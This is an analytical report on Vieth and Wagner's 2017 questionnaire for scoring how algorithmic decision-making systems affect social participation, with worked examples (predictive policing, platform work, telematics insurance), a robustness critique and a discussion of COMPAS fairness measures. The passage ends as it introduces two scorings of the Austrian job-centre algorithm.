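# "Teilhabe, ausgerechnet": Vieth and Wagner's 2017 method for scoring how algorithms affect social participation

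## What the paper is and how it says algorithms can disadvantage people

Companies and public authorities use software to rank job applicants, set insurance premiums, sort unemployed people into support programmes or, as with the US program COMPAS, estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Using software to evaluate people in these ways is commonly called algorithmic decision-making (ADM). *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet*, published by Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner in June 2017, examines how such systems affect people's chances of taking part in society. It offers a short questionnaire that gives each system between 0 and 14 points, to help identify which ones need a closer look. The German title contains a pun that the English one loses. *Teilhabe* means participation, while *ausgerechnet* means both "calculated" and "of all things".

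### Publication and authors

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh, commissioned the paper and published it under a free licence that lets anyone adapt the method. It is the second discussion paper from the foundation's project "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms), which ran from 2017 to 2022. The first, Lischka and Klingel's *When machines judge people* (2017), came out a month earlier and collected international cases. Vieth and Wagner took much of their material on hiring and policing from it. The two papers are not independent, because Konrad Lischka was also one of the two people at the foundation responsible for the content of the second.

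The German version appeared in June 2017, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Calculating participation* (2017), a post on the project's blog, is dated 2 June. The full English translation, Vieth and Wagner's *Calculated participation* (2017), is harder to date because its imprint also gives June, but the foundation's catalogue gives 24 August.

Vieth was then managing a project on European surveillance reform at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. He is now named Vieth-Ditlmann and is head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, where he works on automated decision-making in the public sector and on the sustainability of AI. Wagner was an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and directed its Privacy & Sustainable Computing Lab. He is now professor of human rights and technology at the Austrian university IT:U and directs the AI Futures Lab at TU Delft.

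### Participation, ADM and the legal yardstick

Vieth and Wagner define participation as the equal inclusion of individuals and organisations in political decisions and the fair inclusion of everyone in social, cultural and economic life. To explain the second part, they quote a German advisory council on integration, whose list includes decent housing, health care, schooling, work and leisure. They add that participation requires a minimum of material means, and they hold the state and the community responsible for enabling people to use their chances. The definition is wide enough to cover both a social network's choice of which posts to show and a personality test for job applicants.

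Their definition of ADM is just as wide. It covers the whole process of collecting data, analysing them, interpreting the results and reaching a decision or recommendation. It also includes the people who design the system and those who act on its output. An algorithm in the strict sense, a fixed sequence of steps that turns an input into an output, is only one component.

Vieth and Wagner take their legal standard from the Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz (AGG), Germany's general equal treatment act. By their summary of its first two sections, the act applies to recruitment, hiring, working conditions, union membership and occupational training, and to fair access to education, social security, health care and housing. Their examples of traits on which a system might disadvantage people are race, ethnic or cultural background, gender, sexual identity, physical disability, age, and religion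 or world view. These examples don't include income or address, and the areas of law they list don't include political decision-making. The legal standard is therefore narrower than the paper's definition of participation, and whoever applies the method has to use their own judgement for what the standard leaves out.

### Why the choices around the mathematics matter more

Vieth and Wagner argue that an algorithm's effect on participation comes mostly from outside its formula. They use the everyday example of a route planner. Before a computer can carry out the request "Show me how to get from A to B", someone has to choose the means of transport and decide whether the best route is the shortest, the fastest or the cheapest. Social questions need more decisions of this kind, because friendship or the relevance of a message has no natural unit, so a designer must pick something countable to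 represent it. An employer who wants good staff faces the same problem. Length of service is easy to count, but a system that predicts it will favour the kinds of people who tended to stay in the past, whatever their reasons.

The data involve further choices. A learning algorithm derives its rules from many past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the patterns it finds are usually correlations that don't show cause. The US retailer Target discovered that pregnant women buy an unusual combination of products, and could identify them from their purchases with some accuracy, without customers having to disclose a pregnancy.

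People also interpret the output and decide what happens to the person concerned. They can use the same risk score to give someone extra help or to deny them a place. Vieth and Wagner therefore do not treat a computed result as neutral, and they want any examination of an algorithm to include its social setting.

### How a disadvantage stays out of sight

Vieth and Wagner begin their argument about discrimination by saying that a person can't detect it from a single result. A user whose news feed differs from a friend's has no reason to be suspicious, because personalised feeds are meant to differ. A rejected job applicant learns only that the employer preferred someone else. Someone has to compare a large number of results to see whether anything is wrong.

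Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 200 of them from one district, and the software rejects 300. If 120 of those 300 live in the district, the software has rejected 60 percent of applicants from the district and 22.5 percent of everyone else, a difference that no individual rejection letter would reveal.

In an example from Vieth and Wagner, software regularly screens out a disproportionate number of job applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If such a neighbourhood has low incomes or many immigrants, a rule about addresses keeps out a group that the employer may never have had in mind. Statisticians call the neighbourhood a proxy in this case, because it stands in for another fact, such as income or origin. Removing the question about origin from the application form does little good if the form still asks for an address.

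### Hiring software

Vieth and Wagner develop their argument furthest on recruitment. Surveys at the time indicated that 60 to 70 percent of applicants in the UK and the United States went through automated selection procedures and tests. Some applications never reached a human reader. Employers could set the share that the software would reject immediately, and one test provider put that share at around 30 percent. Vieth and Wagner take this figure from a 2014 *Wall Street Journal* article. It is now twelve years old, comes from a single provider, and does not show who the rejected applicants were.

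The paper has only hints on that question. Experts disagreed about whether the personality tests predicted performance at work, the methods were not transparent, and there was some evidence that certain procedures disadvantaged people from poor neighbourhoods or with medical conditions. Vieth and Wagner note that hiring was already unfair, citing a 2014 study on employers turning down people with "foreign" sounding names. They fear that a program would replace this discrimination with another kind by ignoring applicants' names but penalising them for their address or illness.

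Employers could look for such effects and correct them, but Vieth and Wagner doubt that many will, citing an economic argument from Lischka and Klingel. Companies used the tests mainly to fill low-wage jobs, for which applicants were plentiful. In that market, a system only has to be more efficient than the procedure it replaces, even if it misses the best candidates. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant costs the employer very little when another is waiting, so the money for calibration and testing goes to jobs where labour is scarce and salaries are high. The reasoning is plausible, but Vieth and Wagner give no figures on what employers spend on checking their tools.

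Vieth and Wagner also doubt that the recruiter who formally makes the final choice offers much protection. By then the software has sorted the applications, and the recruiter may lack the time, expertise or information to review an individual case, and is unlikely to revise the result or accept only part of it. This claim matters to their argument because human approval is the most obvious safeguard, but they support it with only one article, published in 2009 by Kelly Hannah-Moffat, Paula Maurutto and Sarah Turnbull. That article deals with probation, and recruiters may well behave differently.

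A more recent thesis, Hilliard (2025), gives a milder picture of selection tools. It uses six empirical studies of two commercial tools to examine how image-based tests and machine-learning scoring affect validity, fairness and bias. Hilliard found acceptable differences in personality scores between subgroups, and found that machine-learning scoring can increase a test's validity, meaning how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. This is evidence against the view that such tools are bound to discriminate, which Vieth and Wagner do not hold either. However, two tools are a small sample, and a modest gap in scores can still lead to a large gap in who gets interviewed, depending on the employer's cut-off. Hilliard also notes that psychologists treat bias and fairness as separate concepts, while machine learning treats them as the same, so a buyer who reads that a tool is unbiased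 needs to know which field's definition the vendor is using.

### Google's job advertisements

Vieth and Wagner's example of gender discrimination comes from online advertising. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used a program called AdFisher to simulate users, 1,000 of them in the main experiment. AdFisher set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for half of the users and male for the other half, sent them all to employment websites, and then collected the ads that Google served.

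The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell groups apart, to test whether the two groups had received different advertisements. They trained it on the web addresses and titles of the advertisements that 900 of the simulated users had received, then used it to predict the gender setting of the remaining 100. In May 2014 its predictions were right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. The simulated women had received an advertisement encouraging people to take high-paying jobs less often than the simulated men.

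When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the difference had nearly disappeared. The classifier's accuracy was 57 percent for advertisements collected on the *Guardian*'s website and 55 percent for those from the *Times of India*, the site used in May, and neither result was statistically significant. Vieth and Wagner omit the July results and write in the present tense that Google shows fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to profiles set to female, which presents a strong result from one month as a lasting property of the system. They do report that the researchers could not establish the cause, and that an advertiser might have chosen to target men.

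The experiment is better evidence for the claim about visibility. A woman looking at her own screen in May 2014 could not have known what was missing from it. Finding the difference took hundreds of profiles that were identical except for one setting.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 Polish job centres had to profile every unemployed person by computer. This replaced a system that, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, had allocated help by broad target groups. Vieth and Wagner write that the software calculated a score from data that included age, gender, disability and family status, and placed each person in one of three categories with different support programmes. Three of those four traits are on their own list of grounds for discrimination, so no proxy was necessary. They write that the data came from an online survey, whereas the Berlin research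 institute HIIG describes interview questions.

The category mattered a great deal because there was little help to distribute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report that fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people got a place on an active labour market programme in 2011. About 90 percent of those registered belonged to a group that the law already treated as a priority, so staff had almost no legal guidance on whom to choose and decided for themselves. The government promised that profiling would make spending more rational and fit the help to the individual.

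The authorities kept the Polish system's scoring logic confidential, so the people it classified could not see how it worked. According to HIIG, the questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, intervened. The scoring rules followed after a court judgment. HIIG's account also complicates the claim that people seldom depart from a computer's output. In practice, how automatic the system was depended on the skills and preferences of the staff who used it, as well as on the designers' intentions.

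Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights objected in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that the law allowed the use of personal data without adequate guarantees. On 6 June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously found the provision behind the profiling unconstitutional but let it stand for twelve more months (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). A new government withdrew the system in 2019. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, describes the case as a successful human rights intervention. It was, but on narrower grounds than Vieth and Wagner's argument would suggest. The judges objected to how the state had regulated the data. They made no finding of discrimination and rejected the complaint that the unemployed had no separate appeal against the type of help assigned to them.

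Later research on the Polish system also supports the view that the mathematics matters less than the choices people make around it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the algorithm, a simple set of rules, with the statute it was meant to implement, and found discrepancies well beyond what translating a law into code requires. They traced these largely to the labour ministry and the employment services, where officials had made political decisions out of public view, rather than to the programmers and statisticians earlier scholars would have looked to.

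### Where software can do better than people

Vieth and Wagner write that people judge inconsistently and with prejudice, citing the psychologists Paul Meehl and Daniel Kahneman, and that ADM can in many cases be the better way to make such decisions. In hiring, they write, an employer who discloses the assumptions behind a selection program and has them reviewed could reduce discrimination.

Their main example of a benefit comes from Chicago, where many homes were built when lead-based paint was in use. They report that in 2013, 10 percent of the city's children under six had blood lead levels above the limit set by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The city and the University of Chicago developed software to predict which children, in which buildings, were most at risk. The researchers had 2.5 million blood test results, each with a date and the child's identity, age and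 place of residence, and the records of 120,000 building inspections. Age, earlier inspection results and the condition of the building improved the predictions most. Inspectors could then visit the highest-risk buildings first, and renovation could begin before a child fell ill.

The address is central here too, but it leads to an inspection instead of a rejection. Vieth and Wagner call the ranking "undoubtedly" a major improvement in public health care, which is more than their evidence supports. They describe the quality of the predictions but do not say how many poisonings were prevented. They concede that renovating all of the old housing would protect more children, and defend the ranking as a way to spend a budget too small for that.

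## How to score a system's potential impact on participation

Vieth and Wagner point out that one can construct a scenario in which almost any ADM system affects somebody's participation. Reviewers can't examine every system at once, so the impact score, from 0 to 14, ranks systems by how strongly they could affect people's inclusion in political, social, cultural and economic life. Systems with high scores should get a closer look.

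A high score means that a system could do a lot of harm, a lot of good, or both. The score doesn't measure how well the system does its job.

In the foreword to Vieth and Wagner's paper, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Konrad Lischka of the Bertelsmann Stiftung explain why they prefer a questionnaire to intuition. They compare a program that prices car insurance by how the customer drives with one that predicts burglaries street by street. The police software scores 10.5 points and the insurance program 2.5, though someone might well find the insurance program more menacing because it monitors individuals.

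Before starting, a scorer should write down which system they are scoring and where it is used, because a broad label such as "hiring software" covers too many products. They should also write down what they mean by participation, since the choice and weighting of the criteria depend on it. Vieth and Wagner expect the test to fit on two or three pages and many of its questions to need little research. They don't regard it as a substitute for a thorough evaluation.

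### Step one: the two filter questions

The first filter question (VA1) is whether the system is digital, meaning that a computer carries out the algorithm. Offices had algorithms long before they had computers. A complex questionnaire, a hygiene guide for employees and a script for administrative staff can all count as algorithms. Vieth and Wagner leave these out to concentrate on cases that raise new questions about participation.

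The second filter question (VA2) is whether the system evaluates people, or characteristics and products clearly associated with them. This covers software that selects posts for a social network, but not software that runs a production line or decides which lift goes to which floor, nor the software behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Vieth and Wagner accept that such excluded cases can matter a great deal for participation, but leave them out to keep the field manageable.

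A yes counts as 1 and a no counts as 0, with no partial scores. If either answer is no, the impact score is 0 and the scorer can stop.

### Step two: the seven criteria

If both answers are yes, the scorer gives the system 0 to 2 points on each of seven criteria, with half points allowed. A criterion gets 0 if it doesn't apply or if the scorer can't judge it in a quick check. A question mark beside any zero that means "don't know" is useful, because the total doesn't distinguish it from a zero that means "no effect".

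Two criteria deal with the actors behind the system, two with its social setting, three with its consequences and none with the technology.

For competition (A1), the scorer asks who supplies or operates the algorithm, how much political and economic power they have, and whether they face real competition. Weak competition scores 1 point, and a monopoly or oligopoly scores 2. State power counts as a monopoly, even if a private company supplies the software. In Vieth and Wagner's example, a visa applicant can't escape the state's power to grant or refuse the visa, so the supplier's legal form makes little difference.

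Dependency (A2) covers what happens when people lose access to the system or its product, including whether a substitute exists and how hard it would be to switch. A system that makes people dependent gets 1 point, or 2 if switching is prohibitively hard. Dependency is a separate question from competition. In crowdwork, where many people take on jobs through an online platform, there are plenty of platforms, but a worker whose ratings and job history exist on only one can't easily leave.

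Self-determination (SE1) concerns people's freedom to change or override the result. A system gets 0 if its users remain autonomous, and 1 or 2 if they have only a formal say in decisions that the software largely makes. For example, a human moderator may officially decide whether to remove illegal content from a website, but time pressure and the design of the software can leave little room for judgement. The "user" here is the moderator, but in the insurance example below it is the customer, so a scorer should note whose freedom they are judging.

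Adaptation (SE2) covers the authority people give to a system's output and how they adjust to it. Social authority scores 1 point, and a strong change in users' behaviour scores 2. Vieth and Wagner use Twitter's "trending topics" as their example. People often took the list for social reality, though they generally didn't know how Twitter compiled it, and various groups adapted to its logic.

Reach (C1) is the number of people affected, and a larger number earns 1 or 2 points. A hiring program used by one company has a small reach. Its reach grows if many companies adopt it, especially if it comes to dominate hiring in a region or industry, where a rejected applicant may be assessed by the same program at the next employer.

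A system gets 1 or 2 points for system change (C2) if it could alter the basic principles of its social setting, such as solidarity. In public health insurance, for instance, members contribute according to their ability to pay. If an algorithm set part of each contribution based on individual factors, the insurance would lose some of that solidarity.

Discrimination (C3) earns 1 or 2 points if the system puts people or groups at a structural disadvantage, or could do so. The scorer looks for patterns by ethnic background, gender, disability, age, religion or a similar trait, including patterns that nobody has found yet but that one can reasonably expect. Vieth and Wagner's example is the experiment with Google's job advertisements.

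Vieth and Wagner don't specify what separates 1 point from 2 for self-determination or the three consequences, so a scorer should explain each score in writing.

### Calculating the total

The formula is:

score = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + C1 + C2 + C3)

In the German edition, and in the summary on the foundation's website reframetech, the last three criteria have the labels K1 to K3.

The method multiplies the sum of the criteria by the two filters because both filter conditions are necessary. If either filter is 0, the whole score is 0, and if both are 1, the sum is unchanged. The criteria are added together because no single one of them is necessary. Platform work, for example, gets 0 for competition, and multiplying the criteria would cancel its 2 points for adaptation and its 2 for system change.

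Summing the scores also gives all seven criteria the same weight. Each is worth up to 2 points, so the maximum is 14. Vieth and Wagner invite readers to add any important factor they think is missing. An eighth criterion worth up to 2 points would raise the maximum to 16, so the scorer would have to rescore older cases before comparing them with new ones.

### Four worked examples

Vieth and Wagner apply the method to spell checking, predictive policing, platform work and telematics car insurance as they were in 2017. The second filter excludes spell checking because the software evaluates words and sentences rather than people.

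Predictive policing software estimates where certain crimes are likely to happen, and the police use the forecasts to plan patrols. The burglary programs rely on the "near repeat" theory, which holds that one break-in temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. Precobs, one of the best-known programs in Germany, tries to recognise serial offenders from only a few facts about each burglary, such as the time, the stolen goods, the type of building and the method of entry. Police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart began a pilot with Precobs in 2015, after burglaries in their state had risen sharply (Gerstner, 2023, *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*).

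Vieth and Wagner don't explain why predictive policing passes the second filter, even though Precobs rates areas rather than named people. A scorer who answered no at that filter would give predictive policing 0 instead of 10.5. The question is easier to answer for the Chicago software they mention, because police there also tried to identify individuals who might commit crimes.

Platform work is arranged through online services that connect clients with workers, and ranges from small computer tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk to driving for Uber. The platform's software does much of a manager's work. It distributes jobs, issues instructions and collects ratings, which help determine who gets future work. Many workers like choosing when and where they work. But workers are easy to replace, because many tasks take little time to learn and, in crowdwork, the competition is global.

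Telematics car insurance bases the price partly on how the customer drives. Vieth and Wagner describe BonusDrive, a plan that the German insurer Allianz aimed at young drivers without an accident history. An app sent driving data to the insurer, and customers who kept their distance and obeyed speed limits received a discount. Allianz did not disclose exactly how it assessed the driving or how the assessment affected the price.

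The table gives the points for all four systems, with Vieth and Wagner's reasons in brief.

| | Spell checking | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital (VA1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluates people (VA2) | 0: no human characteristics involved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Competition (A1) | – | 2: the police have a monopoly on the use of force | 0: many different operators compete | 0: insurers compete |
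| Dependency (A2) | – | 2: everyone depends on public safety | 1: reputation and work history can tie workers to a platform | 0.5: a driving history may not transfer to another insurer |
| Self-determination (SE1) | – | 0.5: officers seem to keep some discretion | 1.5: the software has a considerable effect on its users' autonomy | 0: no apparent effect on customers' autonomy |
| Adaptation (SE2) | – | 1: the forecasts have social authority | 2: people are likely to adapt strongly to the working environment | 1: customers may drive more cautiously, which is desirable |
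| Reach (C1) | – | 1: only a few pilot projects in cities | 0: too hard to judge quickly across industries | 0: voluntary, and only for novice drivers |
| System change (C2) | – | 2: could change the structure of police work | 2: could affect employee representation | 0.5: insurers could also use the data after an accident |
| Discrimination (C3) | – | 2: high potential to reduce it or make it worse | 1: first cases already known | 0.5: the focus on novice drivers could discriminate by age |
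| **Impact score** | **0** | **10.5** | **7.5** | **2.5** |

The 1 point for discrimination in platform work is for discrimination against customers, not workers. Vieth and Wagner refer to customers in the German original, but the English edition doesn't say who is discriminated against.

### German predictive policing since 2017

The policing score needs updating, at least for reach. In 2017 Vieth and Wagner reported 14 pilot projects and tests in Germany. A year later six states were using such software, according to Knobloch's *Vor die Lage kommen* (2018). By 2025 the number had fallen to three (North Rhine-Westphalia, Berlin and Hesse), the civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *New technology old injustice*. But the remaining use is not necessarily small. In North Rhine-Westphalia the State Criminal Police Office uses its own program, SKALA, to give police authorities weekly forecasts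 of burglaries and vehicle crime, according to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*.

AlgorithmWatch found no correlation between the use of Precobs and falling burglary numbers in the three Swiss cantons that had it, and one of them, Basel-Landschaft, has not used it since 2020. Three cantons provide only weak evidence, and the finding would not lower the impact score in any case, because police patrols can stop and question people who live in the area even if they prevent no burglaries.

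German police are still interested in data analysis, despite the smaller number of states. Kilian Vieth, now Vieth-Ditlmann, writes in *Automating Injustice* that police and criminal justice authorities' use of AI-driven analysis, including the profiling of individuals, has grown significantly. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) describes new federal and state rules for automated data analysis and considers that such tools already regularly count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *Polizei NRW vergibt Datenanalyse-Software an Celonis* (Olav, 2026) reports that the police in North Rhine-Westphalia chose Celonis in November 2026 to supply their new analysis software, DAR II. A scorer should treat such software as a new case and not copy the 10.5 from 2017.

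### Step three: reading the result

Vieth and Wagner intend the totals for comparing systems. A system with 11 points is a better candidate for further study than one with 3, but they rule out a general threshold, such as treating every system with 6 points or more as particularly relevant to participation. The points for each criterion also help investigators decide where to begin. An investigation of platform work would start with how workers adapt to the software and what happens to employee representation, and could leave market power for later.

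Vieth and Wagner are less clear about whether a low score is a reason to stop. In the executive summary, they suggest that systems scoring below 3 could be filtered out, but add that other definitions of participation may call for a different threshold. In the main text, they write that it would not be unreasonable to leave telematics insurance, which scores 2.5, out of a deeper investigation. This is compatible with their rejection of absolute statements if the threshold is only a way to decide how to spend limited time. A score of 2.5 then means that other systems should be examined first, not that the insurance is harmless. An organisation that wants a threshold should set it before scoring anything, or it will be tempted to set it just above the score of a product it would rather not examine.

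Vieth and Wagner also propose that several people score the same system and compare their answers, for example in a workshop. They want to know how the score changes when people with different backgrounds apply the criteria, and what each person expects from the system. It makes sense for everyone to score alone first and then discuss the criteria one at a time, because two people can reach the same total for different reasons.

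Telematics insurance would be a good case to try. Vieth and Wagner gave it 0 for self-determination. Yet when they discuss the British insurer Admiral's plan to price policies for novice drivers using their Facebook profiles, they worry that young people who can't afford to turn down a discount aren't really free to refuse. A participant who applied that worry to BonusDrive might give 1 point for self-determination, which would raise the total to 3.5, above the suggested threshold. Vieth and Wagner value such disagreement because it brings out the different courses of action available, and they don't propose averaging the scores. In this case the group could find out how large the discount is and how many young drivers could afford the insurance without it.

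## How to check whether a score can be trusted

The impact score helps to set priorities only if another reasonable scorer would rank the systems in roughly the same order. Vieth and Wagner's rules leave room for judgement at several points, and a different choice at some of them changes the order. The objections and recalculated totals below are this report's own analysis, while the replies rely on what Vieth and Wagner wrote.

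### A filter that can erase the whole score

No single criterion changes the total by more than 2 points, but answering no to the second filter question (VA2) reduces it to 0. The question covers people and what Vieth and Wagner call the "characteristics and products clearly associated with them". Burglary prediction programs such as Precobs rate places, so a strict reader could answer no. Predictive policing would then drop from 10.5 points to 0, the same score as spell checking.

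Vieth and Wagner could reply that Precobs looks for the habits of serial offenders, and that a way of forcing a door is an offender's "product". They could add that they treat an applicant's neighbourhood as a possible source of discrimination in hiring, and that a police forecast about a neighbourhood affects its residents similarly. But both arguments depend on a loose reading of "clearly".

A more practical test is whether the operator will treat some people differently because of the output. Burglary forecasts pass this test because police use them to decide which streets get more patrols. Chicago's lead-paint program also passes, but the software on a production line does not. If the Chicago program used only building records, a strict reading of the filter would exclude it, even though inspectors might still visit many of the same homes.

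### Secrecy lowers the score

Vieth and Wagner give no points for a criterion that a quick check can't settle, so an operator who withholds information gets a lower score. An operator could avoid up to 6 points by hiding the number of people affected, the results for different groups, and how often staff overrule the software, which would delay the system's review.

Vieth and Wagner gave platform work 0 for reach because they couldn't judge this across industries. The full 2 points would raise its total from 7.5 to 9.5. They were less strict with predictive policing, giving it 0.5 for self-determination and 1 for adaptation even though they call its social setting hard to evaluate in a quick check. Without those 1.5 points, predictive policing's total would fall from 10.5 to 9, below the 9.5 that platform work could have.

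Counting an unknown as 0 does keep speculation out of the total, and Vieth and Wagner recommend a detailed study of platform work anyway. A scorer can keep that advantage without rewarding secrecy by giving a range, with each unknown counted as 0 at the low end and 2 at the high end. Platform work would then score 7.5 to 9.5. A wide range is a good reason to ask the operator for more information.

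### Counting the same power twice

The policing example suggests that the seven criteria are not independent of one another. The police get the full 2 points for both competition (A1) and dependency (A2), largely because they are part of the state. Müller-Eiselt and Lischka call the criteria independent in the foreword to the German edition, but the English version does not include this description.

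The dependency score is also flawed because it measures dependence on public safety rather than on the software. Several German states have stopped using predictive policing but still have police patrols. Someone scoring dependency on the program itself might well choose 0.

Merging the two criteria and keeping the higher score leaves policing ahead of platform work by 8.5 to 7.5. Dropping both criteria would tie them at 6.5, but that overcorrects, because the two questions can have different answers, as they do in crowdwork.

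Vieth and Wagner use equal weights without arguing for them, though they accept that the weighting depends on how one defines participation. Someone who cares most about personal autonomy might count self-determination and adaptation three times each, which would put platform work ahead of policing by 14.5 to 13.5.

### Whose freedom, and which direction

Self-determination (SE1) measures a different person's freedom in each example: the officer's in policing, the worker's in platform work and the customer's in car insurance. A resident has no say in a forecast about their street, so scoring policing from the resident's side would raise the SE1 score from 0.5 to 2 and the total to 12. Scoring insurance from the insurer's side could also change the result. If the software sets the discount without any employee stepping in, the SE1 score rises from 0 to 2 and the total from 2.5 to 4.5.

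Vieth and Wagner ask whether people have only a formal influence on decisions that are in fact automated. "People" here fairly clearly means whoever takes the decision. It would be sensible to score that person's influence and to note separately whether the people affected can refuse or object.

The score is also supposed to measure both good and bad effects, but the discrimination criterion (C3) covers only who could be disadvantaged. Under a literal reading, a system that only reduces discrimination would get 0 points on it. Vieth and Wagner apply the criterion more broadly, giving policing software 2 points because it has a high potential to reduce or entrench discrimination. The problem is therefore more in the wording than in how they apply it. A plus or minus sign beside each point would show whether the effect is good or bad.

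### What the changes do to the ranking

The table shows how the totals change when a scorer makes one of these choices and leaves everything else as published.

| | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Strict reading of the second filter | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Doubtful policing scores set to 0, unknown platform reach set to 2 | 9 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
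| Competition and dependency merged (maximum 12) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Competition and dependency dropped (maximum 10) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Self-determination and adaptation tripled (maximum 22) | 13.5 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-determination scored for the person affected | 12 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Vieth and Wagner's general reply to all of this is that their method is a quick first check that anyone can adjust, and that it can't replace a more thorough evaluation. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a 10.5 should be a 9. It is a weaker answer when the ranking of systems changes, because the score is meant for comparing them.

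Platform work scores well above telematics insurance in every row, but platform work and policing swap places several times. The score therefore seems good enough to separate systems that are far apart, but a 3-point gap is little help in deciding which system to examine first.

### COMPAS and the missing measure of fairness

Vieth and Wagner ask whether a system's results show a discriminatory pattern, but they don't name a measure of fairness. The dispute about COMPAS shows why a scorer needs one. The program uses answers to 137 questions to rate an offender's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The data don't include race, but many of the recorded features correlate with it.

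In 2016 journalists at the US news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

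Vieth and Wagner write that the proportion of Black people with a high score but no new offence is "twice as high" as for white people. They don't say which group this is a proportion of. Among people who did not reoffend, the proportion is 1.9 times as high for Black people, so the claim is roughly right. As a share of all defendants of each race, it is only about 1.5 times as high, and as a share of those COMPAS rated as risky, it is lower. "High score" is also imprecise, because ProPublica counted medium scores as well.

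Kolleck and Orwat (2020) get the same figures wrong in *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, written for the Bundestag's technology assessment office. In the summary, they state that 45 percent of Black people in the high-risk group stayed law-abiding, compared with 24 percent of white people. These are ProPublica's percentages applied to the wrong group of people. Their own chapter on COMPAS contradicts the summary, since they report there that 64 percent of the Black and 59 percent of the white defendants rated as risky did reoffend, so 36 and 41 percent did not.

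The confusion is between two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who don't reoffend. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how much the two rates can differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
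| Flagged but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software finds 80 percent of the reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a wrong flag as someone like them in group B. The reason is the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. The quantities are linked by an equation:

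false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of reoffenders found

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If the base rates differ, the other three quantities can't all be equal across the groups unless the software makes no false flags or finds no reoffenders. If flags stay equally reliable in both groups, the software can equalise the false positive rates only by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 percent, it would have to miss 80 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 20 percent in group B.

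The maker of COMPAS, then called Northpointe and now equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists' statistics ignored the difference in base rates between Black and white defendants. Kolleck and Orwat cite rates of 52 and 39 percent, respectively, so the objection is mathematically sound. But it doesn't remove the harm that ProPublica found, because a Black defendant who would not reoffend was still almost twice as likely as a white one to be wrongly flagged. The base rates also count arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

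The false positive rates are also the more trustworthy figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and distorted the figures for how reliable a flag is, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Equal reliability, the measure that equivant prefers, reveals a disadvantage for a different group, women. According to a 2019 study by Hamilton that Kolleck and Orwat describe, 75 percent of the men in the highest risk category reoffended but only 65 percent of the women. Hamilton attributes this disadvantage to COMPAS leaving out sex, a protected trait, although convicted women reoffend less often than men.

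One scorer could therefore give COMPAS 2 points for discrimination because of its false positive rates, while another who looked only at race and at how reliable a flag is might give it 0. Vieth and Wagner could answer that the criterion also covers disadvantages that a system *could* cause, so a serious dispute justifies some points. Scoring this way works for a quick check, as long as the scorer records which measure they used and for which groups.

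### Scoring the Austrian job-centre algorithm twice

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began testing an algorithm in late 2018 that sorts unemployed people by their chances of finding work. According to Kolleck and Orwat, people with more than a 66 percent chance of finding work within six months go into the top group, and people with less than a 25 percent chance of finding work within two years go into the bottom group. Everyone else goes into the middle group, which was to receive most of the money for training and support because the AMS expected the money to have the most effect there.

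The developers published the formula, which subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, 0.15 for a woman's caring duties, 0.13 for being aged 30 to 49, 0.7 for being over 50 and 0.67 for a health impairment. These are weights in the formula, not percentage points. A 35-year-old woman with children loses 0.42, while a man of the same age with children loses 0.13.

The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, replied to critics that the formula shows the disadvantages women already face and so helps the service compensate for them. Whether it helps a particular woman depends on which group she would be in without the deduction. If the deduction moves her from the top group to the middle, she gets more support, but if it moves her from the middle to the bottom, she gets less.

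The two scorings below are also the author's own and are based on the system as the AMS planned it. The cautious scorer accepts the AMS's description and gives no points for effects nobody had yet observed. The severe scorer accepts the critics' expectations.

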